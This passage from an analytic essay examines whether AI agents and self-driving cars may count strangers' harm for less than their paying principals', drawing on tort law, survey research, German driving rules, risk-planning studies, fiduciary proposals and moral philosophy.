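The rule that strangers count in full applies mainly to physical injury and property damage. Someone who loses only money has a much weaker claim. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the general American rule that nobody has a duty to avoid accidentally causing others purely financial loss. Strict liability also concerns physical injury more than financial loss. In *Shepard v. Superior Court*, a California court said that judges had consistently read "injury" in strict liability cases to mean physical injury.

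Suppose Ana's agent accidentally tells a booking website that a restaurant has closed, and the restaurant loses $5,000 in business. The restaurant would probably have no negligence claim against the operator. If a similar mistake cost Ana $5,000, she could try to sue under her contract. So payment can make a legal difference, and an operator that considered only its legal costs would take more care with Ana's money than with the restaurant's.

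Ana's advantage may be small in practice, because the contract can take it away. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and that the new European directive does not cover lost money. The American rule applies only to accidents, so an agent that invented a rival quote to get a lower price from a supplier could expose its principal to a claim for fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts or legislatures might let people recover purely financial losses whenever an agent caused them by breaking the law.

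Some losses are too small to sue over. One of Ana's cancelled tables costs a restaurant about $30 on average, and few owners would hire a lawyer to recover that, even if they had a valid claim. According to Januschewsky, the new European rules remove a €500 deductible for property damage, but that doesn't help the restaurants, because an empty table isn't property damage.

Victims may also be unable to prove who harmed them. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that unlawful behaviour by agents could be hard to detect and its effects hard to prove, and that some companies will be unable to pay. If hundreds of people's agents send complaints to a benefits office and a disabled man's payment arrives a month late, he can't show that any particular complaint caused the delay. A regulator could still limit how many requests each agent may send, because it wouldn't have to identify a victim first.

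Finally, strangers usually have no claim against someone who merely fails to help them, as the warehouse owner found in Moch. Suppose Ana's agent is watching her doorbell camera for parcels and sees a neighbour collapse in the street. If the agent does nothing, the neighbour will probably have no claim against Ana or the operator, even if an emergency call would have taken very little effort, so an agent built only to follow the law could ignore him.

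## May a self-driving car favour its passengers?

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who was in charge of driver assistance and safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, seemed to promise that the company would put its customers first. *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reports what he told *Car and Driver* a future self-driving Mercedes should do if it could save either the people inside it or the people outside: "Save the one in the car." Mercedes soon replied that the magazine had misquoted him. Its official position was that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that the law in Germany and other countries does not let the company favour one life over another.

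Von Hugo reportedly argued that crashes are chaotic and that a car has more control over what happens to its passenger than over what happens to anyone else. That reason doesn't depend on who paid for the car, and an agent that counts everyone equally could accept it in some cases. For example, if the car can either save its passenger for certain or give one pedestrian a 70% chance of surviving, such an agent would save the passenger. But if there are two pedestrians and each would have a 70% chance, protecting them would save 1.4 people on average, while protecting the passenger would save one. A car that still put the passenger first would be using a harm weight below about 0.7.

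The difference in certainty also often favours the pedestrian. A passenger has a seat belt, airbags and a steel body around her, so steering into a parked van at low speed will probably only bruise her. A pedestrian hit at the same speed has no protection.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

Morris thought that a car that put its passengers first would appeal more to buyers, and there was already some evidence for this. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan describe six online surveys of Americans in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published the following year.

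| Survey | People | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save just one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative to save more people? | Median 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects you |
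| 4 | 267 | Share out 100 points among ways of programming a car | A car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law make cars sacrifice a passenger to save ten people? | The average was below the midpoint, probably between 33 and 46 out of 100 |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if the government requires such sacrifices? | Median 21 out of 100, against 59 without the rule |

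Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People wanted others to drive cars that save the most lives, but wanted their own car to protect its passengers. They also disliked the obvious solution of making the cars that save the most lives compulsory.

The 77% in the second survey who did not approve may simply have seen no reason to swerve, since killing one person to save one other leaves the number of deaths the same. They did not necessarily think that a passenger matters more than a pedestrian.

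The questions about buying a car were also stark. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) put a version of the third survey to language models. In this version, the car is crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear. It can run them all over, or plunge into the river and kill you and a member of your family. Anyone who would rather own the car that stays on course is accepting 20 deaths to prevent two, which implies a harm weight below 0.1. Few people would probably defend that number if they saw it written down. Respondents may just have recoiled from paying for a machine that could drown a member of their family.

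*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) questions how far the dilemma extends. In the third survey, people slightly preferred the car that minimised casualties when they imagined riding alone, and preferred the protective car when they imagined somebody else beside them. Cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so more than half carry only one person. A full car would rarely have to sacrifice its passengers, since at least as many pedestrians would have to be at risk. However, the sixth survey included people who imagined being alone, and the compulsory rule still put buyers off.

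Other research supports the moral half of the finding better than the commercial half. The Moral Machine experiment, which collected opinions online from more than two million people, also found that most people want a car to save the larger group, but it didn't measure whether they would buy such a car. Bonnefon and colleagues paid each participant 25 cents for opinions about a product that hardly anyone had used in 2015, and they warned that the reluctance to buy might not last. Someone who orders a robotaxi today is paying for a ride rather than a car, and probably gives no thought to how the software ranks her against a cyclist.

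### The German rules

The Mercedes remark came at an awkward time, because the German government had just asked a group of experts to work out what self-driving cars should do in such cases. The group, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published its report the following June. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers.

Rule 9 of the report covers unavoidable accidents. It forbids distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it forbids offsetting one victim against another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rule also forbids people involved in creating traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

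That last sentence protects strangers for a reason that has nothing to do with payment. Passengers contribute to the danger of traffic by choosing to travel by car, while someone sitting outside a café does not. So the car may not mount the pavement and endanger that person to save its passenger, however much she paid for the ride, and apparently not to save three other motorists either. The rule is harder to apply to other road users such as cyclists, who take part in traffic but create very little of its danger.

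The rule also doesn't require passengers to die for strangers. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, gives an example in the Technical University of Munich's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. A car is on a narrow road with a cliff face on one side and a sheer drop on the other when a child appears ahead, too close for the car to stop. Lütge says that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as hard as it can and stay on the road, even though the child may die.

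On this view, it is therefore worse to send danger towards someone who was safe than to fail to steer it away from someone already in its path. New York's courts drew a similar line between setting a harm in motion and withholding a benefit. The distinction has the same weakness here, because the outcome depends on where the car happened to be pointing. The car also put the child in danger, so it is hard to see the passenger as merely declining to help.

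The commission did not resolve this. It argues in one passage of its report that everyone could agree in advance to cars that minimise the number of victims, as long as the programming lowers the risk to every road user equally and nobody yet knows who the victims will be. In the next passage, it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and its members admitted that they disagreed. But if the first argument is sound, it counts against favouring passengers, because software that favours them doesn't lower everyone's risk equally.

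Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 adopted only part of rule 9. It requires driverless vehicles to have a system that avoids and reduces harm, puts human life above all other interests, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the bans on offsetting victims against each other and on sacrificing uninvolved people, and it didn't require cars to save the greater number. A company could have argued that being a passenger is not a personal characteristic like age or sex, so the act let it protect its customers first.

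A decree of June 2022 removed that argument. Under it, a car that can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives must not give those people's protection a lower priority than its occupants' protection. The harm weight w therefore may not be less than 1 in such cases. The rule does not stop a manufacturer from setting w higher, so a German car could legally favour pedestrians over its passengers. However, the rule covers only danger to life, and most road injuries are not fatal. For non-fatal injuries, the decree relies on a general statement that the safety of occupants, other road users and bystanders must all have the highest priority.

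### How software divides up risk

Hardly any journey involves a choice between two certain deaths. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, argue that the focus on such dilemmas has drawn attention away from everyday decisions, such as how closely to follow another vehicle and when to give way to a pedestrian. A car that gives a cyclist an extra half-metre of room moves that much closer to oncoming traffic. Neither the passenger nor the cyclist is likely to be hurt on any one journey, but over millions of journeys these choices affect how many passengers and how many cyclists are hurt.

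Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp wrote software that makes these choices explicitly. The planner they describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* repeats the same routine many times during a drive:

1. It generates a large number of paths that the car could take over the next few seconds.
2. For each path, it estimates the risk to every person nearby, including the car's own occupants.
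3. It sets aside any path on which the risk exceeds a fixed cap, unless every path does.
4. It scores the remaining paths for risk, progress and comfort, and takes the one with the best score.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain that prediction is. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed. For a car of mass M that hits a stationary pedestrian of mass m at speed v, the change in the pedestrian's speed is

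M / (M + m) × v

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The planner leaves out property damage, age and sex, and it has no input for who is paying.

The cap rules out some manoeuvres that would otherwise look worthwhile. If overtaking a cyclist would raise the risk above the cap, the car stays behind, however late its passenger is.

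The risk score then combines four principles. The first is the average risk to everyone. The second is how unequal the risks are, which the planner measures by comparing people in pairs. The third is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The fourth is responsibility, which gives less weight to people who created the danger.

The robotaxi from the earlier example could expose its passenger to a 1% risk and a cyclist to a 3% risk, or its passenger to 2% and the cyclist to 1%. The second option does better on both of the first two principles, because it reduces the average risk from 2% to 1.5% and the gap between the two people from two percentage points to one.

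But the principles can also conflict. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* mentions a published critique that makes this point about the planner. Suppose, for example, that the robotaxi has a third option, which gives the passenger and the cyclist a 2% risk each.

| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Gap | Average + gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2% | 1% | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
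| C | 2% | 2% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the two principles have equal weight, C gets the better score, although it doubles the cyclist's risk and does nothing for the passenger. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a familiar objection to valuing equality for its own sake. With only two people, the planner can avoid it by giving equality less than half the weight it gives the average. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all the principles equally in their tests, but only as an example, and they did not recommend any particular weights.

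The responsibility principle works as a weight on harm. If the planner assigns someone a responsibility of 0.4 for a dangerous situation, it is meant to count that person's risk at 0.6 in the average. A pedestrian who illegally runs out in front of the car would lose some protection. Geisslinger and colleagues keep responsibility below 1 so that no one's risk is ignored entirely. They also assign a little responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle, because its mass and speed create danger on the road. Passengers would therefore count for slightly less than people on foot.

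This discount is easier to defend than one based on payment, because it depends on what people have done to create the danger. It could still treat people very unfairly, since Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a car may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, pedestrians and cyclists faced much less danger under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the risk to the car was about the same. The results were less clear for the few accidents that occurred, in which other road users as a whole suffered about as much harm under both planners. The tests also left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated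 road users could not react to the car.

### The view from the other car

A self-driving car may detect that it has room to overtake and pull in safely, while the driver it is overtaking doesn't know it is there because it is in his blind spot. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues) argues that earlier planners were wrong to estimate every risk from the car's own point of view. The planner it proposes also estimates how well other road users can predict what the car is about to do. If they can predict it well, the car can safely merge into a fairly narrow gap; otherwise it should wait for a bigger one.

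One study tested three versions of a self-driving car in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merging lanes and motorways. An egoistic version minimised risk as seen from the car, an altruistic version minimised risk as seen by everyone else, and a collective version averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%.

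The altruistic version, which ignored the risk to its own passengers, produced more total risk than any other version, including the one that ignored the risk to everyone else. It put its own car in considerable danger but didn't consistently make other people much safer than the collective version did.

The collective version delayed its passengers very little, covering on average only about 1% less distance than the egoistic version in the same time. At the T-junctions, which made up most of the scenarios, it tended to let an approaching car go first, where the egoistic version turned in front of that car.

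These figures measure estimated risk, not injuries, and a planner will naturally do well on the quantity it is designed to minimise. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the car. The benefit to other road users varied a good deal across the low, medium and high levels of uncertainty they tried.

### Does protecting others cost the passenger anything?

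A self-driving car could still behave unfairly under fair rules, because training doesn't always produce the behaviour that the rules describe. Li and Okhrin trained a driving agent by trial and error on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded in American cities by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, then tested it on 75 new ones. The ethical version had to limit a combination of average risk, inequality and worst harm, much like Geisslinger's planner. The selfish version had to limit only the risk to itself. They trained each version with three different limits and compared them with a standard version that had no limit.

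| Limit | Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Strict | Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Medium | Selfish | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Medium | Ethical | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Loose | Selfish | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Loose | Ethical | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| None | Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The ethical version was safer for other people at all three limits and safer for the car at two of them. Li and Okhrin conclude that driving considerately also protects the passenger. At the loose limit, however, a passenger would be slightly safer in the selfish car, by 0.006, while everyone else would be worse off by 0.020. If we take the averages at face value, only an agent with a harm weight below 0.3 would choose the selfish car at that limit.

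The selfish version was also much safer for other people than the standard one. Avoiding a collision protects both vehicles, so a car designed to protect only itself will still keep its distance from a lorry. It has less reason to keep its distance from a cyclist, who can do it little damage. In one scenario, the standard version squeezed past a cyclist on a two-way road with oncoming traffic, while the ethical version stayed behind the cyclist.

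Training did not always work for the simpler agents in the study. One of them, trained with the strict limit, put other people at more risk in its ethical version (0.213) than in its selfish one (0.158). A company could truthfully say that this agent was instructed to drive ethically, but not that it did. Results also varied widely between scenarios, and the researchers made the task easier than real driving by predicting pedestrians' and cyclists' movements from the paths they actually took, with some random error added.

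If results like these hold up on real roads, passengers have little to gain from a car that favours them, since most of what makes driving safer helps everyone. The remaining conflicts still matter to the people who lose out.

### Who should choose the setting?

In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed giving owners an "ethical knob". Its settings would range from favouring other people, through treating everyone alike, to favouring the car's occupants. The owner would decide, as drivers now do in an emergency, and would bear some responsibility for the choice. Bonnefon and colleagues had already asked whether a buyer who knowingly picked one version would be to blame for the harm it did.

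The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year for a single setting that everyone must use. They reasoned that letting owners choose would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a selfish setting saves its owner one injury for every two that it causes to others. The invented figures below show one owner's risk in injuries per 100,000 people a year.

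| Your setting | Others choose the impartial setting | Others choose the selfish setting |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 | 12 |
| Selfish | 9 | 11 |

You are safer with the selfish setting whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk rises from 10 to 11. A rule requiring the impartial setting would bring the risk back to 10, so even owners who care only about themselves should welcome it.

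The table leaves out people who only walk or cycle and never ride in such cars. They have the most reason to want a compulsory rule, because their risk rises from 10 to 12 if all owners switch to the selfish setting, and they have no setting of their own to protect them. They are also the least able to bargain for such a rule.

However, a compulsory setting takes a moral decision away from the person in the car, and people disagree about what the right decision is. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that a rule that deters buyers could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the arrival of safer cars. Geisslinger and colleagues seem inconsistent about who should decide. They call user choice an important requirement but say that the weights should come from a consensus of all road users. Lütge suggests that a neutral body should keep a catalogue of standard scenarios and test cars on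 them before they go on sale.

A knob that only let an owner shift risk from others to herself would meet some of these objections, since she can consent for herself but not for a cyclist. The German decree already allows this in principle. It would not suit every journey, because a mother who is willing to take such a risk when she is alone may not have the right to take it for the child in the back seat. In a robotaxi, where strangers may share a ride, the company would probably have to choose the setting.

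### What robotaxi companies disclose

Robotaxi companies do not publish how much weight their software gives to passengers and to people outside the car. Some cars may have no explicit weights because their software learned its priorities in training, and the only way to identify those priorities would be to study how the car drives.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes much of this information. Waymo also publishes its own comparisons with human drivers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

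That is good news for people outside the car, but it doesn't reveal the harm weight. A car with quick reactions and a clear view in every direction could avoid most crashes and still favour its passengers in the few it can't avoid. Averages are also a poor guide to any one case. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

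Better evidence could come from robotaxis, which spend part of the day driving to their next customer with no passenger to protect. If companies published how their cars behave with and without passengers on similar streets, researchers could see how much extra risk people outside bear when a customer is on board. Some difference would be reasonable, because even a car programmed to weigh everyone's safety equally has to account for one more person when it carries a passenger. A large difference would suggest that the car is programmed to give the passenger's safety more weight than that of people on the pavement.

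A car can also harm a bystander because its software fails to detect her. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to get out of the way of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Pulling over after a crash normally helps other road users, but software can't give any weight to harming a person it hasn't detected, even if its designers intended it to.

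No carmaker or robotaxi company appears to sell software that protects its customers more at the expense of other people. But carmakers have long sold heavier cars, which do this by changing speed less in a collision and making the lighter car change speed more. When two cars of equal mass collide head-on at 50 km/h each, the speed of both changes by 50 km/h. If one weighs twice as much as the other, its speed changes by about 33 km/h and the lighter car's by about 67 km/h.

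## Can payment morally justify counting a stranger's harm for less?

Drivers may legally buy a heavy car that protects them but puts other people at greater risk. That doesn't settle whether a customer's payment morally justifies an agent in accepting more harm to someone else. People who think it does can appeal to the loyalty professionals owe their clients, to the way economists measure value, or to the lives that a product that favors its customers might save if many people use it.

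### The lawyer as a friend

Lawyers take sides for money, and most people accept this. In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), the legal scholar Charles Fried asked whether a good lawyer can be a good person when she devotes her skill to one client and ignores others who may need it more. He answered that she can, because people may favour their friends without first checking that nobody else is worse off, and a lawyer is a kind of special-purpose friend. Kennedy (2025), in a tribute to Fried, quotes his view that we may "reserve a portion of our concern and bestow it where we will".

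By the same reasoning, an AI agent could be Ana's special-purpose friend. Few people would object to a man pulling his friend out of a river before a stranger, so perhaps they shouldn't object to Ana's robotaxi protecting her before a cyclist.

An obvious objection is that friends don't charge each other, but a more serious one for AI agents is that a lawyer's loyalty doesn't depend on payment. A lawyer who takes a case for free owes the client the same loyalty as one who charges $1,000 an hour, and if an employer pays for an employee's lawyer, the lawyer still owes loyalty to the employee. If loyalty justified giving cyclists less weight, it would do so equally for a subscriber, a user of the free version and a child in the back seat. Loyalty could therefore be a reason to favour principals, but not to favour paying principals over the rest.

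### What the fiduciary proposals ask for

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to act in the interests of the people who rely on them. Several researchers want similar duties for AI agents, or for the companies behind them. They mainly worry about companies that use an agent against its user, as the travel company did when it encouraged its agent to recommend sponsored flights.

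Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other companies' websites as well as from Amazon. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put a duty of loyalty on developers and operators, not on the software itself. These companies would have to:

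- disclose business relationships that could influence the agent
- avoid steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that seriously hurt the user's interests
- use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to more
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in finance.

Disclosure wouldn't be enough by itself, because users can't see the options that the agent passed over. Courts probably wouldn't create the duty, because under agency law a principal is expected to control the agent directly. Congress would therefore have to act. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

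All four duties concern how a company treats its own users. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and harmful departures from the user's instructions. That list doesn't clearly cover an agent that injures a stranger while doing exactly what its user asked.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) explains that loyalty in this sense forbids a fiduciary to profit at the client's expense without the client's consent, but is not an unlimited commitment. Erickson's ideal agent could still refuse illegal or highly unethical requests, and Erickson thinks it may matter whether a harm falls only on the user or also on other people. A duty of loyalty can therefore require an agent to buy Ana the $425 item instead of the $450 one without settling how her robotaxi should treat a cyclist.

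In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) go further. They want agents that users control and that act exclusively in their users' interests. If both sides of a deal had one, neither would depend on a self-interested company in the middle. They accept that such agents could do damage, so they also propose clearinghouses, independent services that would process deals between agents and watch for harm to outsiders. An agent that cares only about its user therefore needs someone else to protect third parties, and there is no clearinghouse to protect a cyclist from a robotaxi.

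### Why lawyers may take sides

The reason lawyers' own rules give for favoring clients depends on how courts work. According to Kansas Courts' *Preamble*, a lawyer can fight hard for a client and assume that justice is being done "when an opposing party is well represented". In court, the other side usually has a lawyer too, and a neutral judge presides. The philosopher David Luban argued in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that even this system excuses much less than lawyers think. A cyclist in front of a robotaxi lacks the protection of a lawyer or judge and has perhaps a second to respond.

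Professional rules also limit what lawyers may do to outsiders. Spahn (2018) quotes an American Bar Association model rule against tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. Ana's ten restaurant bookings would meet this low standard because they have another purpose. Another model rule lets lawyers reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

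Therapists can have a stronger duty to third parties. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger, even though Tarasoff was not the patient and had paid the psychologist nothing.

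Fried also set a limit. He thought a lawyer could help a client take advantage of an unjust law, because the legal system is responsible for the injustice, but could not personally lie to people or abuse them. A robotaxi that hits a cyclist is much closer to a lawyer who personally lies to or abuses someone, because no legislature decided that the cyclist should bear the harm.

The law also doesn't let human agents pass all the blame to the person they work for. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* suggests that AI agents should at least never do what would be illegal for their users. Morally, too, Ana can't give her agent a permission she doesn't have. If it would be wrong for her to push a man off the pavement to get past him, it would also be wrong for her to pay someone else to do it.

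### How much favouritism can Ana hire out?

Ana does have some permission to put herself first. Consequentialists believe that people should do whatever has the best results overall, so Ana would have to give up her holiday whenever the money would do strangers slightly more good. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1994) replies that people have their own lives to lead and naturally care about them more than an impartial observer would. A person may therefore choose a worse overall result, as long as others lose no more than some multiple of what she would otherwise have to sacrifice. If the multiple is five, Ana may keep $100 unless it would do other people more than $500 worth of good.

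A multiple of five is the same as a harm weight of one fifth. So if Ana may count strangers' losses at a fifth of her own, it seems she should be able to hire an agent to do the same.

Payment can sometimes justify putting a client before a stranger. Suppose two toddlers fall into a pond, and a nanny is paid to look after one of them. She may pull that child out first, as his mother would, and few people would object that she does it for money. But she may not pull the other child off a floating log to make room for him, and even his mother may not do that.

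The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised this difference as an objection to Scheffler in 1984. If the multiple lets someone keep $10,000 instead of saving a stranger's life, it seems to also let him kill a stranger to gain $10,000, because the gains and losses are the same. Most people accept the first choice, or at least make it regularly, but reject the second. Scheffler returned to the problem in "Prerogatives without Restrictions". One solution is that people may favour themselves when deciding whom to help, but not when deciding whom to harm. Ana could then hire an agent to help her first, but not to injure people for her.

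Many of us would hesitate to condemn a driver who swerves into a cyclist to save her own life, because she is terrified and has half a second to react. Those facts excuse her, but they don't make the swerve permissible. Engineers who write the same swerve into software lack that excuse, since they have months to think about it and are in no danger. Our hesitation to condemn the driver therefore doesn't show that software may count a stranger's harm for less.

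The company has no permission of its own to discount a stranger's harm further, either. A human taxi driver has his own life to protect as well as his passenger's, but a robotaxi company has only its revenue at stake. If Ana may count a stranger's losses at a fifth of their full weight, her being a good customer doesn't allow her agent to count them at a tenth.

### What a risk is worth to people with different incomes

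Economists often measure the value of safety by willingness to pay, the most that someone would give to avoid a risk. Suppose Ana would pay $900 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and a cyclist who earns much less would pay $90. If 10,000 people like Ana each paid $900, they would spend $9 million to prevent one expected death among them. Economists call this the value of a statistical life:

Ana: $900 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9 million

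Cyclist: $90 ÷ (1/10,000) = $0.9 million

An agent that maximised total willingness to pay would therefore give the cyclist a harm weight of 0.1. It would move a risk from Ana to him even if that made the risk five times greater. She would gain safety worth $900 to her and he would lose safety worth about $450 to him, so the agent would count a net gain of about $450. If agents did this a million times, they would prevent 100 deaths among people like Ana and cause 500 among people like the cyclist, and they would count the result as a gain of about $450 million.

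An economist could reply that both people might gain from such a trade. If Ana paid the cyclist $600 to accept the extra risk, she would be $300 better off and he would be $150 better off, by their own estimates. But on the street, nobody asks or pays him. The standard test of efficiency requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers. The cyclist might also refuse $600, since people usually demand more to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove one they already face.

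His $90 doesn't show that he values his life less than Ana values hers. If he has a tenth of her income, giving up $90 may be as hard for him as giving up $900 is for her. An agent that adjusted for this would count the two risks equally.

At most, the efficiency argument supports favouring rich people, whether or not they are customers. If the robotaxi were carrying a student and the cyclist were a wealthy surgeon, the argument would imply that the car should protect the surgeon. The fare is also a poor guide to what passengers would pay for safety, because they pay it to get somewhere.

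American agencies base the value of a saved life on willingness to pay, which they estimate largely from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. But the Department of Transportation applies one figure to everyone, whatever their income. Its braking rule therefore valued every life it expected to save at nearly $12 million, so a pedestrian in a poor district counted for as much as one in a rich district.

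Officials who have tried to value some people's lives at less than others' have met strong opposition. In 1995 a report by the United Nations climate panel included estimates that valued a life at about $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones, the same ratio as between Ana and the cyclist. Officials from poorer countries protested. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped an alternative calculation that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults.

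The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a more careful case for varying the figure. A rule that forces poor people to pay $300 for protection they think is worth $90 leaves them worse off in their own judgment. This is a reasonable objection to making people buy expensive safety for themselves, but it doesn't justify discounting the cyclist's injuries in the robotaxi's decisions, because the cyclist isn't buying anything.

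### What money should not decide

During the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union army in 1863 could pay $300 to stay at home. The army still needed soldiers, so it took someone else. The political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses this payment in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), where he argues that different goods should go to people for different reasons, such as medical care to those who are ill and prizes to those who earn them. He considers it unjust for money to buy every kind of good. His list of things nobody should be able to buy includes public office and exemption from military service.

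The $300 payment closely resembles buying a car that puts its passenger first. It moved the danger of war to someone with less money without reducing it. Buying a better helmet is different because it doesn't make anyone else less safe. Walzer's argument therefore counts against selling customers an exemption from a danger that somebody else must then face, but it doesn't require everyone to have equally good safety equipment.

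Michael Sandel (2012) makes two separate objections to markets in *What Money Can't Buy*. One is unfairness, because poor people may have little real choice about what they sell or go without. The other is corruption, because putting a price on something can change how people treat it. Equal incomes would weaken the unfairness objection to cars that put their passengers first, but the corruption objection would remain. A company would still be selling one person's safety to another, and its engineers might come to see harm to people in the street as an expense of providing the ride.

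Sandel's second objection is harder to prove. People already pay for safety in many ways, and a parent who buys a car seat doesn't seem to value other children any less. The comparison is limited, though, because a car seat doesn't endanger other children.

### A selfish car that saves lives

The adoption argument counts everyone's life equally and still ends up defending a car that doesn't. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads. A self-driving car that gives everyone equal weight would prevent 90% of the deaths if it replaced all other cars, but only 30% of drivers want one. A car that puts its passengers first would prevent 85%, and 50% of drivers want it. If deaths fall in proportion to uptake, the results are:

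Equal weight: 0.30 × 90% = 27% fewer deaths

Passenger first: 0.50 × 85% = 42.5% fewer deaths

The selfish car would save 155 more people a year. Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues give some reason to take this claim seriously, because people were much less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them.

The people outside might be better off too. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people killed are in vehicles and 400 are on foot or on bicycles. At full uptake, the passenger-first car would prevent 95% of the deaths inside vehicles and 70% of those outside, or 85% overall. The equal-weight car would prevent 90% of the deaths in each group.

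| Car on sale | Uptake | Lives saved inside vehicles | Lives saved outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 30% | 162 | 108 | 270 |
| Passenger first | 50% | 285 | 140 | 425 |
| Equal weight | 50% | 270 | 180 | 450 |

If the first two rows were the only options, even a cyclist should prefer the passenger-first car. It would save 32 more people outside vehicles because it would replace many more human drivers.

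But the law can make the outcome in the third row possible. If every company has to give people equal weight, buyers can't go to a competitor for a car that favours them. At 50% uptake, the equal-weight car saves 40 more people outside vehicles, but 15 more people inside them die. One seller can't achieve this by itself, because it would lose customers to the others. That is a reason to have a common rule, such as the German one, rather than leave the choice to each company.

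But a rule can't stop people from keeping their old cars. In this example, uptake of the equal-weight car would have to reach about 47% before it saved as many lives as the passenger-first car. If uptake stayed at 30%, the rule would cause 155 more deaths a year. Between 39% and 47%, fewer people outside cars would die than with the passenger-first car, but more people would die in total. So the rule's effect depends on how many people would buy the equal-weight car once the passenger-first car was no longer available, and surveys about imaginary cars are weak evidence of that.

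Governments could also increase adoption without endangering anyone, for example by subsidising the safer car. A robotaxi company may gain few passengers by favouring them, since they are paying only for a ride. The adoption argument is even weaker for Ana's assistant, because nobody's life depends on more people using one to book restaurants. The argument works only where wider use of an agent would itself prevent a lot of harm, and it supports only as much favouritism as is needed to persuade people to use the agent.

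### People who never agreed

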